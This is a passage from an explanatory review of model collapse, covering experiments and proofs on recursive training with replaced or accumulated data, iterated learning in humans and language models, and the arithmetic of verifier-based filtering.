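Alemohammad and colleagues also found that the digit generator did not keep getting worse when each generation received 2,000 new real images along with 2,000 generated ones. Its error settled at a level that did not depend on how much real data the first model was trained on.

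### Larger models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains language models of a billion parameters or more from scratch over several generations of unfiltered output. The experiments with larger models start from pre-trained ones. *ForTIFAI* (2025), for example, describes recursive training of LLaMA 3 and Gemma 3 in which each round adds a new portion of real text and the current model rewrites all the earlier portions again. Its main claim is that a modified training loss reduces the degradation.

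The most informative large experiment is probably Liu and Han's *Break Step* (2026), which used eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on those. Most chains ran for three generations. Liu and Han tracked the share of four-word sequences in the output that were unique.

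For one of the models, StableLM-2-1.6B, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It ended at 0.95 with a change to one line of the program, which set the seed (the number from which a computer generates its random draws).

The effect comes from vLLM, a program that researchers use to run language models. To choose a token, it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token whose probability is highest relative to its number. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, all texts in the batch get the same random numbers at the same position, so the same few words have an advantage at, say, the fifth token of every text. Fine-tuning on these texts makes those words more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, they get the same advantage again. After three generations, one phrase appeared in nearly all the texts of the worst-affected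 chains.

With this fault, seven of the eight models ended with a share between 0.045 and 0.38. When each text had its own seed, all seven stayed at 0.98 or above. Liu and Han also examined the released data from a peer-reviewed collapse experiment on Gemma-2-27B. That experiment used one seed per batch, and they found about as much copying in its data as this fault would produce. Some published evidence of rapid collapse may therefore be partly a software artefact. This fault cannot explain the *Nature* result, because that experiment used beam search, which makes no random draws.

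The loop still did harm after the fault was removed. Five models drifted slowly, roughly as the theory predicts. The other three, one Granite and two Qwen models, became incoherent within three generations, even though a filter selected the better half of their output. Their share of unique sequences stayed high because gibberish seldom repeats itself, so measuring variety alone would not have revealed the failure.

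Liu and Han do not explain why some models broke down and others of similar size did not. Their setup, three rounds of fine-tuning on about 2,000 short texts, is also very different from how developers build a new model. But the experiment does show that very small models are not the only ones that degrade in such loops.

The table lists the main chains in which each model learned mostly or entirely from its predecessor's output.

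| Experiment | Model | Data regime | Decoding | Filter | Generations | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million parameters, fine-tuned | Replace with real prompts, or 10% real data kept | Five-way beam search | None | 9 | Perplexity, by 20 to 28 points from 34; only slightly with 10% kept |
| Le | 125 million, fine-tuned | Replace, or 10 to 50% fresh real text | Temperature 1 | None | 10 | Perplexity, from 47 to 102 under replace; 41% of rare words lost |
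| Guo and colleagues | 350 million, fine-tuned | Replace | Top-p 0.1 to 0.9, temperature 0.3 to 0.7 | None in the main runs | 6 | Variety of wording, and of grammar in most tasks |
| *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* | 10.6 million, from scratch | Replace | Temperature 0.8 | None | 50 | Variety, down to a single expression by generation 39 |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Image generators, from scratch | Replace | With and without bias towards typical images | None | Up to 10 | Quality and variety without the bias; variety with it |
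| Liu and Han | 1 to 4 billion, fine-tuned | Replace with real prompts | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95, penalties for repetition | Kept half the texts | 3 in most chains | Variety, quickly, when the seed repeated; otherwise slow drift in five models and incoherence in three |

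## The argument that collapse comes from discarding real data

Most of the chains that degraded used none of their original data after the first round, or only a little of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues object that old pages stay on the web when a new model comes out, and that a developer who saved a copy of the web in 2020 can still train on it. They argue that collapse comes from discarding the original data. If each training set contains everything in the previous one plus some new output, they say, later models stay about as good as the first, even when generated text makes up nearly the whole pool.

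### Why the errors stop adding up

They prove this for a chain of linear regressions, a setting they took from Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. Each output is a weighted sum of d input numbers, with fixed weights, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those.

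Under replace, each model's weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new estimation error. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and the nth model has an expected squared error of

error(n) = n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The fraction is the error of the first model, which saw only real data.

Under accumulate, the nth model learns from n batches of equal size. Because every batch uses the same inputs, the model's weights are the average of the weights that each batch would give by itself. The first n − 1 batches average out at the previous model's weights, and the newest batch gives those same weights plus a new error. So the average moves by only an nth of that error:

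weights(n) = weights(n − 1) + new error / n

The error from the second batch is weighted by 1/2, the error from the third by 1/3, and so on. The squares of these weights add up, so the nth model's error is the first model's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². That sum stays below π²/6, about 1.645, however large n is.

The first model is the one fitted to real data, so n = 10 is the tenth model, after nine rounds of generated data. Its error is 10 times the first model's when each round's data replaces the previous data, and about 1.55 times when the data accumulates. The nine rounds therefore added 9 times the first model's error with replacement and about 0.55 times with accumulation.

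The lower error under accumulate might come only from its larger training sets. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe suggested a regime that tests this, in which the training sets grow just as fast but come entirely from the latest model. The error is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 2.93 for the tenth model. So in this setting the size of the training set accounts for most of the difference between 10 and 1.55. But this sum slowly grows without limit, and the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept.

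### The same comparison with language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens. In each round, the current model generated a new dataset of the same size at temperature 1, and they trained a newly initialized model for one epoch on that round's training set. The table gives the loss on held-out stories.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, accumulate | Fourth model, replace |
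|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

When newly generated text replaced the old training data each time, the loss of the GPT-2 chain had reached 2.91 by the tenth model. When the training sets were fully generated but grew as fast as they did when old data was kept, the fourth GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.18. The size of the training set alone therefore does not explain the advantage of keeping old data in a real network either.

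Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 greatly widened the gap between replace and accumulate. Under replace, the tenth model had a loss of 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with 6 for the first model. Under accumulate, the fourth model's loss was 1.75, almost the same as in the run at temperature 1. Keeping the original stories seems to protect against biased sampling as well as random sampling error, at least for a few rounds.

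These losses fell when data accumulated, whereas the regression predicts a modest rise. One likely reason is that the fourth model made a single pass through four times as much text as the first, so it trained for four times as many steps. The accumulate chains also had only about five models, so, like the face generators of Alemohammad and colleagues, they can't show what happens over dozens of rounds.

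The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. For a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, the loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulating. For a variational autoencoder (a type of image generator) trained on celebrity faces, the error kept rising under accumulate, though much more slowly than under replace. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, a loss in the tails of the distribution that occurred even though no photographs were discarded. The same network could still reconstruct glasses and hats in photographs it was given, so it had not lost the ability to represent them.

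### When there is too much data to train on

If each model trains on all the data accumulated so far, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first, and needs about a hundred times as much computation if its size stays the same. Developers have limited budgets, so "accumulate and subsample", in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool, may be closer to what they can afford.

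Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, compared all three regimes on bell curves, kernel density estimates (smooth curves built from individual data points) and fine-tuned language models. Replace led to collapse in every setting. Test losses did not diverge under accumulate, but performance worsened gradually under accumulate-and-subsample.

A simple case shows why subsampling falls between replace and accumulate. Suppose each model estimates only the mean of a bell curve with a known spread. The errors under replace and accumulate then follow the same formulas as in the regression, and a short calculation gives the errors under subsampling. The table shows all errors as multiples of the first model's error.

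| Position in the chain | Replace | Fully generated, growing sets | Accumulate and subsample | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd model | 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 10th model | 10 | 2.93 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| 100th model | 100 | 5.19 | 2.90 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 2.93 | 1.64 |

With subsampling, noise enters twice: when a model generates new data and when the next model trains on only part of the pool. But each batch changes the pool less than the one before, so the error stays bounded. A rare word missing from one sample also stays in the pool, where a later sample can include it, whereas it would be lost if each new batch replaced the old data.

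This is somewhat reassuring, though less so for facts than for words. The hundredth model trains on about one per cent of the original documents. If only one document contains a fact, the model probably won't be trained on that document, and will learn the fact only if earlier models reproduced it correctly in the text they added.

### Errors that do not average out

In the regression, a model generates only the outputs and the inputs stay real, so whole regions of the data can't disappear. A language model generates all of the data, so Apratim Dey and David Donoho extended the argument, in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), to exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the bell curve. With enough samples per round, the error after any fixed number of rounds is again at most a constant multiple of the first model's.

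Their result does not cover the case where the number of rounds grows along with the samples and the real share shrinks towards zero. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) address this case in *When Models Don't Collapse*, for a wider class of models and under two main conditions. The model's probabilities must change smoothly with its parameters, and near the true values, every change in the parameters must affect the distribution of the data. If each round adds n samples, the error in the parameters then stays, with high probability, below a constant times 1/√n for any number of rounds, provided n grows with about the fourth power of the logarithm of that number.

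Barzilai and Shamir also prove that keeping the original data is not enough by itself. They construct families of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second fails with a fixed probability, even though the original data are still in the training set. These families are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. The second condition is the doubtful one, because large networks have many redundant parameters, and changing some of them does not affect the output.

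The guarantee also assumes that the program samples from the model exactly as trained. Top-p sampling and low temperatures break this assumption, and the resulting errors are all in the same direction. If every batch has the same small bias b, the accumulated average moves by b/2 in the second round, b/3 in the third, and so on. The total is 1.9b by the tenth model and 4.2b by the hundredth, compared with 9b and 99b when each new batch replaces the earlier data. Accumulating data greatly slows this kind of drift but does not limit how far it can go.

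If the sampling procedure always excludes a rare word, that word occurs only in the original text. It stays in the pool, but by the tenth model it is ten times rarer than at the start. The missing glasses in the generated faces may be an example of this, although nobody has traced the cause.

The rate at which generated data are added then matters a great deal. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their setting "maximally pessimistic" because models put their output on the web without any control, but each round adds only as much data as there was at the start. They mention an earlier image experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a chain deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. This apparently happened only when each round added twice as much generated data as the whole existing pool. At that rate, random errors would do little harm, since such large batches contain little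 noise. A constant bias b would shift the average by two-thirds of b every round, which is nearly as bad as replacing the old data entirely.

### One real data point per round

In May 2026, King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". The announcement concerns a theoretical paper in *Physical Review Letters*, which first appeared as the preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025).

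They study exponential families in a version of the replace regime. Each round uses M samples from the current model and m samples from outside, and then discards them all. With m = 0 and standard maximum-likelihood fitting, the chain ends in an absorbing state, meaning one that it can never leave, such as a model that produces only one output. With m = 1 it can escape. The parameters never settle on one value, but over a very long run they spread out in a stable way around the truth, with a probability density proportional to

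exp(−2m × D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's distribution fits the outside data. M does not appear in the formula, so the effect persists however many generated samples accompany the real one.

The method needs one new data point in every round, which is easy to miss in the announcement. "Prevents" means only that the model avoids the absorbing state. For the mean of a bell curve, the formula implies a typical error of about 0.7 standard deviations when m = 1, about the same as averaging two real observations. By comparison, if M is a million, a model trained on a million real samples would have a typical error of 0.001 standard deviations.

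The problem is worse for rare events. Jangjoo and colleagues analyze a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens in a fixed period. If the true average is 0.1 events per period and each round includes one outside observation, their formula implies that the model's estimate is below about 0.01 half the time. The event is nearly absent for long stretches, though it never disappears permanently.

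The result also has limited relevance for developers because the outside data point takes on the order of M rounds to have its effect. With a million samples per round, that is about a million generations of models, and the single real observation would make almost no difference in the first ten or hundred.

The researchers are more careful than the announcement. They write that whether outside data help, and how much, depends on the details of the model, and that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics behind their proof allows for. Their proof also needs a condition used in Barzilai and Shamir's proof, which is doubtful for neural networks. King's College London adds that the team has found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hopes to test larger ones. The paper is good evidence that a very small outside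 influence removes total collapse in simple models, but it does not show how much real text a developer should keep.

### Bounded error and wasted data

Error can stay below a ceiling and still be high, and the strongest opposing result concerns this possibility. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strong Model Collapse* that even one generated example per thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their setting is again regression, but with a single round of training. A generator whose rule is slightly wrong produces the outputs for a share p of the examples, and c² measures how wrong the rule is.

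With unlimited data, the fitted rule becomes a weighted average of the true rule and the generator's rule. It therefore misses the truth by p times the gap between them, and the squared error can't fall below

floor = p² × c²

Adding more data with the same mixture cannot lower this floor. Giving the generated examples less weight has the same effect as reducing p, so it lowers the floor but removes it only if the weight falls to zero. Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. In a simplified model of neural networks, Dohmatob and colleagues find that increasing the size can make the damage worse. They also find that beyond a certain size, which may be extremely high for large datasets, increasing it further can reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

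The floor exists for any constant share of generated data, but it may be very low. If p is one in a thousand, the floor is a millionth of c². Suppose the generator learned its rule from T₀ real examples. In a simple regression, a developer would then need about T₀/p² examples before the ordinary error from limited data fell to the level of the floor. That is a million times T₀ for a share of one in a thousand, a hundred times T₀ for ten per cent, and four times T₀ for half. The headline figure is therefore mathematically correct, but it matters little in practice unless the generator is much worse than the model that learns from it. Larger shares are more worrying. When the team trained GPT-2 models on mixtures that included generated text, the generated text slowed the gains from additional data. The team expected a plateau with still more data, but its runs did not reach one.

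This does not contradict the result on accumulating data. In that regression, the tenth model has 1.55 times the error of the first, so the chain is stable, but the developer would have done better to add no generated data at all. If the developer had collected nine more batches of real data instead, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of the first model's. The tenth model's error is about fifteen times that.

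In a similar comparison using TinyStories, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained the 9-million-parameter model on a fifth of the stories, about 94 million tokens. "Real" again means the original stories.

| Training data | Tokens processed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 94 million real tokens, one pass | 94 million | 2.56 |
| 94 million real plus 282 million generated, one pass | 376 million | 2.28 |
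| 94 million real, three passes | 282 million | 1.99 |
| 470 million real, one pass | 470 million | 1.82 |

Adding generated stories lowered the loss, but going through the same real stories three times lowered it much further with less computation. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the extra training steps rather than the content of the generated stories. Training on five times as many real stories worked better still. Although the models were small, the stories very simple and the generated ones unfiltered, the results suggest that accumulating raw output is safe but not especially useful.

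A third measure of the risk is the share of real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that training loops that mix real and synthetic data have a maximum safe share of synthetic data, which depends on the task, and that training is more stable when every round keeps a meaningful share of real data. Under accumulate, however, the error can stay bounded even as the real share falls towards zero. Only one per cent of the hundredth training set is real, but half of the set comes from the first fifty batches, whose errors are still small. Text from early models therefore helps to limit the error, as real text does, but the percentage of real data does not distinguish it from the latest output.

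### How realistic the assumptions are

The measure that matters depends partly on what developers will do. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many alarming results rest on conditions that nobody would create in practice. They say a realistic forecast should assume that computing power and datasets grow from one model to the next, data quality improves, generated text accumulates alongside real text, and the share of real text falls.

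Most of the experiments in which models degraded look unrealistic when measured against this list, because they kept the dataset at a fixed size and discarded the old data. Past training runs support the assumption that datasets grow, since Meta trained Llama 3 on more than ten times as many tokens as Llama 1. But this growth protects a model only if the new tokens contain new information. Some researchers expect the supply of good human-written text to run out. If generated text then provides all the growth, the dataset can keep expanding without gaining information, as happens in the regression.

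The assumption that data quality will improve is harder to accept. Quality improves because people or programs select and clean the data, and part of the dispute is whether selection can offset the damage from generated text. A forecast that assumes better data at every step therefore assumes part of its conclusion. Selecting for quality can also reduce variety, as it did when Guo and colleagues discarded the stories that a grammar checker rated lowest.

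By contrast, the assumption that the share of real text falls is pessimistic, and including it strengthens Schaeffer and colleagues' case. It may be too pessimistic, since people keep writing, and fresh real data kept the error steady in Alemohammad and colleagues' digit experiment.

The assumption that data accumulate seems right for text that already exists. A company that has stored a copy of the older web can't lose it to later contamination, although a newcomer who starts today may have trouble collecting the same text. The more serious objection is that old text preserves information only about the topics it covers. All the proofs assume that the original data represent one fixed distribution, but the world changes. Text saved in 2020 contains nothing about a law passed or a disease discovered in 2026, and models may have written many of the pages about them from the start. For such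 topics there is no clean first batch to keep, so the developer has to find reliable new text or check what the models have written.

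## Chinese whispers among people and among language models

The proofs for word tables and bell curves treat most errors as random noise, but people who pass a message along tend to make errors in a particular direction. In a 1932 book, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking people to reproduce a story or picture from memory and giving each reproduction to the next person to study. Smith (2025) recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Iterated Learning* how linguists rediscovered the method in the late 1990s to study how languages change. Researchers have since run such chains with music, social stereotypes and birdsong, and in general whatever is easy to learn spreads along the chain.

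Human language is also passed along a chain of this kind. Children learn it from people who learned it the same way, with no original to check it against. If learning from other learners always destroyed information, languages would have decayed long ago.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the long-run outcome of such a chain. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability before the learner has heard anything. The prior represents everything that makes a language easy or hard to adopt, including the limits of memory, and need not be inborn. The learner updates the prior on what the previous speaker says, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities (the posterior), and speaks it to the next learner.

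Their example has two languages, A and B, each with one word that speakers use for some objects and not others. Suppose the languages agree on half the objects, speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 60 per cent. Each learner observes one speaker's response to one object.

1. If the languages agree on the object, the response is no help, and the probability of A stays at 60 per cent.
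2. If the response fits only A, the probability of A rises to 0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 97 per cent.
3. If the response fits only B, it falls to 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95), or 7 per cent.

A speaker of B produces these three kinds of evidence 50, 2.5 and 47.5 per cent of the time, so the next learner has about a 36 per cent chance of adopting A. If the previous speaker uses A, the chance is 76 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives the probability that each later learner speaks A.

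| Learner | First speaker used A | First speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76% | 36% |
| 2nd | 66% | 50% |
| 3rd | 63% | 56% |
| 5th | 60% | 59% |
| Limit | 60% | 60% |

By the fifth learner, the original language makes almost no difference, because the first message influences the chain only once while the prior influences it in every generation. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability of each language converges to its prior probability for any number of languages and any amount of evidence, as long as all learners share the same prior and the chain can get from any language to any other.

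More evidence slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. With one response per learner, the first speaker's influence shrinks by 60 per cent in each generation. By the same formulas, that influence would take about 44 generations to halve with ten responses per learner.

The outcome is more extreme if learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random. In the example, A's probability then ends up at 95 per cent. It would reach the same figure from any prior between just over 50 and just under 95 per cent, so even a very slight prior preference for A is enough. This version may be closer to language models, since Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret training by gradient descent as choosing the most probable hypothesis.

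Human learners also drift in a consistent direction. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites an experiment by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever the starting relationship.

These results add the learner's preferences to the theory of model collapse. In a chain of word tables, chance alone determines which words survive. A learner with preferences pushes the chain towards what is easy for it to learn, which may include things missing from the latest data. In Le's fine-tuning experiment, the pre-trained weights acted much like a prior, putting rare words back into the text.

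### Why languages do not shrink to a few words

The easiest language to learn may be useless. In 2008, Kirby, Cornish and Smith had people learn an artificial language with words for 27 meanings, each from the previous participant's output. According to a re-analysis in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), the number of distinct words fell from 27 to between two and five within ten generations. In other chains of participants, the experimenters removed homonyms, words with more than one meaning, from the material each person studied. An average of about 16 distinct words survived in these chains, compared with about four without this filtering. The difference is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 20 words.

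The filter was a substitute for the need to be understood, which Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) studied directly in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, using simulated learners and laboratory experiments. Transmission alone produced degenerate languages, which use the same word for many meanings, while transmission combined with communication produced compositional languages, in which parts of a word or sentence stand for parts of its meaning.

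Suppose the 27 meanings combine three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. A language with 27 unrelated words can express them all but is hard to learn. A language that uses one word for everything is easy to learn, but a listener can't tell which meaning is intended. A compositional language can distinguish all 27 meanings with only nine parts, one for each shape, colour and movement.

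The drift towards easy patterns can therefore improve a language if something protects its distinctions. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper on model collapse and smaller languages, argues that a model's preference for dominant patterns is not purely harmful. But it warns that a chain can lose differences between closely related items, and that low-resource communities may be harmed as a result.

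Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths (2024) brought this research into the debate with *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*, a one-page letter published in *Nature* eight weeks after the article by Shumailov and colleagues. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu, the letter uses the trade-off between compression and expressivity in human language to explain the damage from self-training. On this view, a chain of models that only imitate each other resembles transmission without communication. The remedy would be to add an equivalent of the human need to be understood, so that text that fails to convey its content drops out of the chain.

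The analogy has limits. People in these experiments simplify partly because they can't remember 27 arbitrary words, whereas a large network can memorize far more. The training loss also penalizes a model for ignoring distinctions in its data, even if nobody uses the text to communicate. Most research on iterated learning assumes that all learners have the same preferences, and Smith lists the effect of mixed preferences as an open question. This matters for the web, where a new model learns from many different models and people.

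### A fixed model that rewrites its own text

Chinese whispers among language models does not require retraining. A program prompts a model to rewrite a text, then passes the result to a fresh copy of the same model to rewrite again. The model's parameters never change, so only the text can degrade, and the model will rewrite the next original text as well as it rewrote the first.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains for 50 steps with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. They started from 20 human texts and repeated each chain five times. They asked the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

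They looked for attractors, values towards which a property moves from many different starting points. To find them, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is zero, all texts end at the same value, and if it is one, the differences between them stay the same. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5 and an intercept I of 6, a text of difficulty 20 would end at 16 and one of difficulty 8 at 10. Both would have moved halfway to 12, the difficulty at which a text would not change.

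Texts at later steps often differed significantly from those after a single rewriting, so testing one response is not enough to predict how a text will change over a chain. The attraction was stronger with open-ended instructions than with constrained ones, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Fine-tuning a model could move an attractor or change its strength. The results resemble the drift that Griffiths and Kalish describe, although Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors the way people do.

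Models can also learn a new language from examples in a prompt, which again leaves their parameters unchanged. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had language models learn artificial languages in a chain and use them to communicate. After one generation the languages were much easier for the models to reproduce, similar to what happens in human experiments. But communication did not become more successful, and some languages ended up using the same signal for different things, which the researchers had expected the communication stage to prevent. They point out that a model can hold far more text in its prompt than a person can remember, so it may have less need for a compact, structured language.

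These experiments show the direction in which a model changes text. They do not show model collapse, which requires training, but they are relevant to it. A model trained on text that models have rewritten several times learns the accumulated changes along with the content.

### Ten generations of retraining, with three filters

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B in a loop that included retraining. They began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts at temperature 0.8 with a top-p cut-off of 0.95. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original pre-trained model on this output, so that every learner began with the same preferences, as in the mathematical theory. They ran each condition for ten generations with five random seeds.

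Their main measure is a compositionality score, the correlation between similarity of meaning and similarity of grammatical form. For example, "The nurse handed a cup to the patient" and "The boy threw a ball to his sister" both describe a transfer from one person to another and share a sentence pattern. The score is higher when sentences with similar meanings more consistently have similar forms.

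The researchers kept all the generated text in one set of chains, a random 70 per cent in another, and the best 70 per cent in a third. To select the best, they had a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rate how well each passage served for answering questions, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B. In the sentence-analysis test, the model has to convert new sentences into logical formulas.

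| Measure | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality, generation 3 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Compositionality, generation 5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Compositionality, generation 10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Sentence-analysis test, generation 10 | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms, generation 10 | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

Without a filter, compositionality rose to a peak of 0.47 in the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Random selection made no significant difference, while task-based selection kept the score above its starting point. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Its score peaked at 0.48 and ended at 0.34 without a filter, and ended at 0.47 with task-based selection. Guo, Wu and Yiu consider the rise and fall the decisive evidence, because ordinary theories of collapse predict only a decline. In their account,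 the drift towards simplicity first makes the language more regular and then removes its distinctions.

The rise might only mean that the models had cleaned up inconsistent web text. To check this, the researchers started another chain from artificial, highly regular text. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. This control is weak because the 0.02 rise is no larger than the gap between individual runs and their average in the main experiment's last generation.

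The changes in verbs are also hard to reconcile with the theory. The models increasingly wrote forms such as "wringed" and "swimmed", and by the tenth generation even "goed". Every model started from weights trained on ordinary English, in which "went" is far more common than "goed". If those weights act as the prior, the chain should drift towards ordinary usage and keep "went". The sampling settings, which favour likely words in every round, or some bias of fine-tuning may have outweighed the prior, but the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

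There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. It appeared as a preprint in May 2026, though its acknowledgements thank reviewers for the CoNLL 2026 conference. It reports large effects confirming all five of its predictions, but it used only five seeds per condition. One table lists the prediction that syntactic constructions will degrade faster than morphological ones such as the passive, and the paper counts this as confirmed even though the opposite happened. It also treats a fall in the Zipf exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 as a sign of narrowing, although a lower exponent normally means that word frequencies have become more even. The drop in vocabulary from about 28,000 to 14,000 words is better evidence of narrowing. The paper also attributes the *Nature* letter by Smith and colleagues to Shumailov and colleagues, an error that doesn't affect the data but suggests hasty checking.

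The filter comparison is the most useful part because both filters discarded the same amount of text and only the task-based one helped, but it doesn't show that communication was the reason. The judge was a larger model from outside the chain, and it brought in information that the smaller models might not have had. When the researchers replaced it with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, the final score was nearly the same, at 0.47, so the benefit did not depend on the judge and the trained model being from the same family. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that neither judge took part in a conversation, and a one-way check on quality may have been enough to produce the benefit.

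## The argument that checking lets a model improve on its own output

In Guo, Wu and Yiu's ten-generation experiment, a judge that could only keep or discard passages held the models' compositionality above its starting level. Supporters of checking go further and claim that, with a good enough verifier, a model can improve by training on its own output. A well-known theorem seems to rule this out.

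### Where new information could come from

Suppose a model's training data never mentioned the mayor of a certain village. The model can write a million articles about the village without revealing the mayor's name, because everything in them comes from the model and from random numbers. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, base this objection on the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information about the source of the data. Let X be the task, Z(t) the model after t rounds, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A loop without outside input then obeys

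I(X; Z(t + 1)) ≤ I(X; Z(t))

A verifier raises this ceiling, because its verdicts can depend on the real task. If S stands for the verdicts, the limit becomes

I(X; Z(t + 1)) ≤ I(X; Z(t)) + I(X; S | Z(t))

The added term is the information in the verdicts that the model does not already contain. It makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it, and it may be small, since a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If a model asked for a mayor's name found 1,000 names equally plausible, someone who knew the answer would have to judge about 1,000 guesses, on average, before the right one came up. One sentence in a real document would supply the name. Checking is therefore a poor way to teach facts, and it works best where the model already produces correct answers fairly often.

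Another reply is that a model may be unable to use all the information it contains. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the examples of AlphaZero, a program that learned sophisticated strategies by playing against itself, and mathematicians, who derive new results from axioms. In both cases, computation produces something useful without outside data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that more computation can improve access to information, but points out that it can't produce more information than the inputs contain. Learning about the outside world still requires observation or independent verification.

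So the objection holds for the mayor's name but is much weaker for a model that solves a certain kind of equation four times in ten. That model already has a working method, and training may get it to use the method every time.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is correct, and the verifier accepts correct outputs at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. The accepted set then contains correct and wrong outputs in the ratio p × a to (1 − p) × b, which means that

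odds of being correct after filtering = (a / b) × odds before filtering

If the next model reproduces the accepted set exactly, its answers have the same odds of being correct as those in the set. With p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the odds start at 2 to 3, and the filter multiplies them by nine each round. They are 6 to 1 after one round, or 86 per cent correct, and 54 to 1 after two, or 98 per cent correct. The table compares this filter with three others.

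| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 40% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Weak: a = 0.9, b = 0.6 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Random: a = b | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Good, but blind to half of the errors | 40% | 55% | 57% | 57% |

In the last row, the verifier accepts half of the original errors at the same rate as correct answers, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the model. The filter removes nearly all the other errors within two rounds and has little effect after that. The shared errors grow from 30 to 43 per cent of the output, as they and the correct answers replace the errors that were removed. If the verifier accepts a shared error slightly more often than correct answers, at a rate of 0.95 instead of 0.9, that error doubles relative to the correct answers about every 13 rounds.

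Repeated filtering can also make a rare success common. With the good filter, a method that works once in 1,000 attempts would work 87 per cent of the time after four rounds. But if the method never works, its odds of success stay at zero regardless of the verifier.

The formula does not measure variety. If a question has a common correct solution and a rare one, the filter accepts both at the same rate, so the rare one can still be lost by chance during sampling. The average can also hide large differences between questions. A model that solves one question 76 per cent of the time and another 4 per cent of the time averages 40 per cent. Even with a perfect verifier, 95 per cent of the accepted answers would then come from the easier question, unless the developer limits how many answers each question may contribute.

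### Filters that worked

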